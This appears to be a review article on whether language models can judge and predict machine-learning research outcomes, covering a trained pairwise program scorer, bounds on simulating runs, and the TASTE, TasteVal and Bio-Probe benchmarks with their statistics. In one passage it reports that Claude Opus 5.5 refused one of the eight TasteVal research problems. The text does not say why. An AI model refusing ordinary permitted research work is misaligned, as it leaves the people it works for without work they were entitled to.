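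Lee and colleagues' version, ForeCritic, reads the task description, a report on the data and two complete programs, then outputs the probability that each program would get the better test score. It has nine billion parameters and started as Kev-9B, a general model for choosing among fixed options. The training and test data came from Zheng and colleagues, who had collected 18,438 pairs of programs written by agents for 26 tasks, with the winner of each pair. Lee and colleagues trained on 5,000 of these pairs and kept 12,438 for the final test.

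| How the better program is chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Kev-9B, before training on outcomes | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted, without reasoning | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted, with reasoning | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted, with reasoning | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted, with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Run both programs and compare validation scores | 72.2% |
| ForeCritic | 79.4% |

The Qwen figures cover 9,879 of the test pairs, while Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and the validation scores on their full collection. The clearest comparison is between ForeCritic and Kev-9B, which have the same design and were given the same material. Training on outcomes added 25 points, while reasoning added 0.3 points to Qwen's accuracy.

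ForeCritic did better than running the programs and comparing their scores on validation data, which developers set aside to check their work. This is possible because the final test uses different data, and ForeCritic had learned from test scores on the same 26 tasks. Many of the programs also appeared in its training pairs. When both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%, but Kev-9B also did worse on those pairs, so training still added 23 points. Weighting all tasks equally gives 72.7%. The collection leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, so an agent's real choices may be harder.

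ForeCritic's probabilities are also useful for deciding when to run the programs. ForeCritic gave the program it chose a probability of at least 0.9 in 38% of pairs, and 95% of those choices were correct. An agent could accept these choices and run only the programs in the remaining pairs.

### What a predicted outcome cannot add

An alternative to ForeCritic is to have a language model predict how each program would run and then pick the one with the better predicted result. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Let η₁ and η₂ be the probabilities that each program wins, given everything the scorer can read, and let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities that the scorer picks each one. Then

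$$P(\text{correct})=\pi_1\eta_1+\pi_2\eta_2\le\max(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

Suppose the text of two programs leaves a 70% chance that program A wins. No scorer that reads only this text can be right more than 70% of the time. If a model imagines one run of each program, and A wins in 70% of such imagined runs, picking the imagined winner is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Imagining many runs and picking the more frequent winner raises this to the 70% limit. Training program A on a small sample of the data could raise the limit itself, because it would produce new evidence.

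The limit also applies to ForeCritic, and a perfect predictor of runs could reach it. Real models usually fall short, and reasoning about a run may bring them closer. The limit is therefore consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that predicted observations helped an agent in ALFWorld.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons why predicting a run may still be worse than choosing directly. One is that errors can build up over the stages of the run:

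$$|\hat q-Q|\le\min(1,H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}})+\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$$

Here *q̂* is the estimated value, *Q* is the true value, *H* is the number of stages, ε<sub>sim</sub> is the largest prediction error at any stage, and ε<sub>eval</sub> is the largest error in judging the final result. With ten stages, an error of 0.02 at each and no error in judging the final result, the estimate can be off by at most 0.2. The actual error may be smaller because the stage errors can partly cancel.

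The other reason is that a model can learn to predict the wrong parts of a run. Suppose a log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and has "yes" in 10% of its irrelevant entries, while program B succeeds 30% of the time and has "yes" in 90%. A crude model that fits a single rate to all eleven entries estimates 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it prefers the worse program. A model trained only on the success entry would prefer A. The example shows that this failure is possible, but a large language model could avoid it because it can predict different rates for different entries.

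The experiments don't show whether predicting a run is better or worse than skipping the prediction, because Lee and colleagues did not use the same 5,000 pairs to train a model that predicts runs. ForeCritic's lead over the prompted models is strong evidence for training on outcomes, but it is only weak evidence that the prediction should be skipped.

### New tasks and complete agents

All 26 tasks in the main test also appeared in training. Lee and colleagues ran a small test on ten tasks from another collection, MLE-Dojo, one of which was in the training data. ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of its judgements, compared with 63.7% for a prompted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning switched off. The test used only 91 pairs of programs, each judged in both orders, so the difference could be due to chance. ForeCritic had already selected these programs for an agent to run, which may have made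 them unusually hard for ForeCritic to tell apart.

ForeCritic also ran inside three agents on the same ten tasks. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced running the candidates during the search, and in ForeAgent, it replaced a language-model judge.

| Agent | Average score, original | Average score, ForeCritic | Time per task, original | Time per task, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 53 min | 12 min |
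| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 62 min | 8 min |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 69 min | 15 min |

The time savings are large, but the scores are hard to interpret. On three of the ten tasks a lower score is better, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better programs. The same problem affects the agents' losses with a weaker selector. Each agent also made only one scored run per task. Training ForeCritic took 33 GPU-hours, not counting the runs that produced its labels.

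### Agreement with safety researchers

Many research proposals have no test score to learn from. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well language models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They built the benchmark in several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by human researchers and worked out questions that might have motivated them.
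2. After discarding poor questions and adding some written by hand, Baig and colleagues kept 45. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each.
3. Four of ten recruited researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.
4. The benchmark kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

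The result was 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One model wrote every proposal, so self-preference gives neither proposal in a pair an obvious advantage.

The filtering was necessary because the researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. On the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

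Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best. It matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. The lowest score among the 19 models was about 41%. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, but the final scores average over both orders.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, even when told not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If this figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

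### How much can 92 pairs show?

If a model guesses on *n* independent pairs, its score has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

The standard error for guessing on 92 pairs is 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored 60%, at the upper edge of that range, with a 95% interval of 50% to 70%. The researchers scored 77% on 85 pairs, with an interval of 68% to 86%. If the two scores are independent, the researchers' lead is 17 points, plus or minus 13. The researchers were therefore probably better, but the size of their lead is very uncertain.

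The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs overlap. Each proposal appears in 3.7 pairs on average, so one unusual label can affect several results. If the 92 pairs contain only as much information as 46 independent ones, models that guess would score between 36% and 64%.

Picking the best model also tends to overstate its accuracy, an effect called the winner's curse. If 19 models each guessed randomly once on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%. Averaging over prompts and orders should reduce this effect somewhat. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is a sign of real skill. It improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, but both tests use the same pairs, so they aren't independent evidence.

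The labels are also limited because they record opinions about proposals that nobody had carried out. The researchers read 15 proposals in 90 minutes and discussed them for another hour, which comes to about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor the models, which had no web search, had the resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but not how much weight to give importance.

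### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

Models have done much better when measured results decide the score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight machine-learning research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tested model only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. The model sees each solution's validation score before choosing its next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of use on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

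Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard. The main measure compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach *s* and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. When a model's score is far from the experts', Jaffe and Sherburn link the two through several such comparisons with other models.

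Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems, and the multipliers often differed between them by factors of ten or more. The model refused one problem, but its average fell only slightly, to 2.25, when every participant was scored on the other seven. Its runs cost an average of $282, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including the experts' pay.

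The models still had weaknesses in interpreting results. The strongest experts repeated an experiment at the start to measure random variation, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified used an invented component, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Most of the solutions from the better runs combined published methods.

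### Predicting results in advance

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately, using 1,173 completed experiments from four of the problems. A model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and predicted the new score. The error for each prediction was

$$e=\min\left(2,\ \frac{|\hat y-y|}{d}\right)$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted score, *y* is the real one, and *d* is the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores have typically changed by 0.03 and a prediction is off by 0.02, the error is 0.67.

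Predicting that nothing would change gave an average error of 0.61. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, which puts their error near 0.41. They predict much better than the no-change rule but still miss a large part of each result. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

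Biologists' unpublished results can also be used to test prediction, because a model can't have read them during training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test built from 21 unpublished results by seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. But with one yes-or-no question per result, a model that guesses could easily score anywhere from 29% to 71%, so a test this small can detect only large differences in skill.

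### How a model can fail one test and pass the other

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but on four TasteVal problems its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best experts. Since the same model produced both results, newer models alone do not explain the contrast between the two benchmarks.

One reason is that feedback makes up for poor judgement. Suppose each experiment tests one change, and a good change raises the score by a point while a bad one lowers it by a point. A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time runs 20 experiments and keeps only the improvements, gaining 6 points. Adopting all 20 changes without seeing any results would lower the score by 8 points. Another researcher, whose ideas work 13% of the time, needs about 46 experiments to gain 6 points. The first researcher gains 2.3 times as much per experiment, even though 70% of their ideas fail. In TASTE, a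 model judges somebody else's proposals once, with no experimental results to correct its judgement.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by withholding the validation scores and the scoring method from the models on four problems. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The models still had some feedback, because they built their own tests in almost every run. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts kept access to the scores, so the figures understate how well the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions.

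The benchmarks also test different parts of research. TasteVal supplies the problem, while many choices in TASTE depend on which problem is worth studying. Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found, in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model could lose points for correctly predicting a result they didn't expect. Finding out how often this happens would require carrying out the proposals. Baig and colleagues based the benchmark's 50 proposals on human proposals that allow up to $15,000 a month for computing over four months. At that rate, carrying out all 50 could cost $3 million in computing alone.
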